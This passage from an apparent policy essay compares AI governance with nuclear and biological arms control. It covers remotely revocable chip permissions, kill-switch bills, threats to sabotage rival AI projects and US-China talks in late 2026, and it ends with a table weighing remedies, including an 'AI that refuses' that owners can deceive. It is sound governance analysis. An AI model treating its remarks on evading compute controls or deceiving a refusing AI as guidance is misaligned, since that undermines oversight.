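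Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can verify limits on each other's weapons when those weapons are large and easy to count. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed as much to this decline as the treaties did.

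Inspectors have found it much harder to detect secret programmes. Iraq had joined the non-proliferation treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors discovered the extent of its weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Even the superpowers' agreements lasted only while both sides wanted them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which it accused Russia of violating. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

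A large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile base, and inspectors could count the chips inside it. But a company can copy a model in minutes, and satellites can't detect a better way of training one. In these respects AI is more like biological weapons, which most countries agreed to ban in 1972 without a system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

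In 2025 Buterin suggested designing large AI chips to keep running only if several international bodies renewed permission every week. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold permission and cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. That would slow everyone at once, so nobody would fall behind by stopping. But every major chipmaker would have to take part, and a government that feared having its chips switched off would want to make its own.

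Governments could also build the most advanced AI together. A joint project would only have to keep A's chance of winning at 0.5 or higher, so A could be weaker than it was in the province example. But either partner could copy the weights and leave. Governments failed at something similar in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two countries never agreed on the plan.

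Herd hopes for a moratorium in which, at best, the first governments to have AGI see how dangerous the situation is and forbid anyone else to develop it. They share its benefits widely to win other countries' support and use their own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Later they use it to build an AI with good values that can be left in charge. Until then, the excluded countries would depend on the generosity of governments that were becoming too strong to challenge. Those governments would be making the same kind of promise as B in the province example, so their offer would be more convincing if large benefits arrived before the other countries gave anything up.

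Sharing medicines and cheap electricity would be safer than sharing the AI models that produced them, because recipients could put the models to military use. In the 1950s Canada and the United States agreed to help India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Without any agreement, governments may threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as in mutual assured AI malfunction.

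### Laws and talks in December 2026

In early December 2026, governments were a long way from a moratorium. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared answers, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

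Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards, because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Such talks can reduce misunderstandings, but they barely weaken the incentive for a preventive war.

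At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This could stop two automated systems from fighting a war before anyone noticed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer might technically satisfy it by approving each of a machine's plans after a few seconds. The agreement also would not have helped the valley, where people gave the orders. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) call the improvement in relations fragile and cite the new chip restrictions as one of the strains. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

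In Washington, Congress has several bills before it but has passed none of them. In September it had proposals for a "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of them to move. Hashim and colleagues compare three more detailed bills that were under discussion by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

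| Bill | Main approach |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

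The SAFE AI Act would help most with sudden shifts in power, because it would let officials slow automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and an American law would not slow a Chinese project. Its liability rules would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that harm third parties, but would not cover an AI that helps its owner attack somebody, because the owner intended the attack.

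Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think measures such as independent risk assessments and less racing would probably reduce the dangers of both misuse and loss of control. Some outside checks may begin before any law requires them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### The remedies and the three motives

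Most of these remedies limit what people can do, regardless of their motives. A few address a single motive, as when a trial takes the place of revenge, or when Catholics and Protestants accepted mutual toleration in 1648.

| Remedy | Wanting to be ahead | Wanting to punish | Wanting others to obey one's norms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners of powerful AI | Fewer rivals, but each has more to gain | Keeps weapons from small groups with a grudge | Keeps weapons from most fanatical movements | Concentrated power |
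| Better defences | Makes conquest harder | Weak if the avenger only wants to hurt people | Makes it harder to impose rules | A well-defended attacker has less to fear |
| AI that refuses | Blocks wars for supremacy | Blocks massacres but can allow trials | Blocks forced conversion | Owners can remove or deceive it |
| Much greater wealth | Strong if people care mainly about their own share, useless if they care only about rank | Little effect | Little effect on sacred values | People may compete over rank instead |
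| Verified agreements | Reduce the fear of falling behind | Help to identify the attacker | Can protect each side's way of life | Secret cheating and withdrawal |
| Trials, apologies and compensation | Little effect, and may hurt the offender's pride | Strong if the wish to punish has a limit | Help only if both sides accept the rule | The offender must usually consent |
| Mutual toleration | Little effect | Removes some causes of new grievances | Strong if neither side expects to win | Leaves rulers free to oppress their own people |
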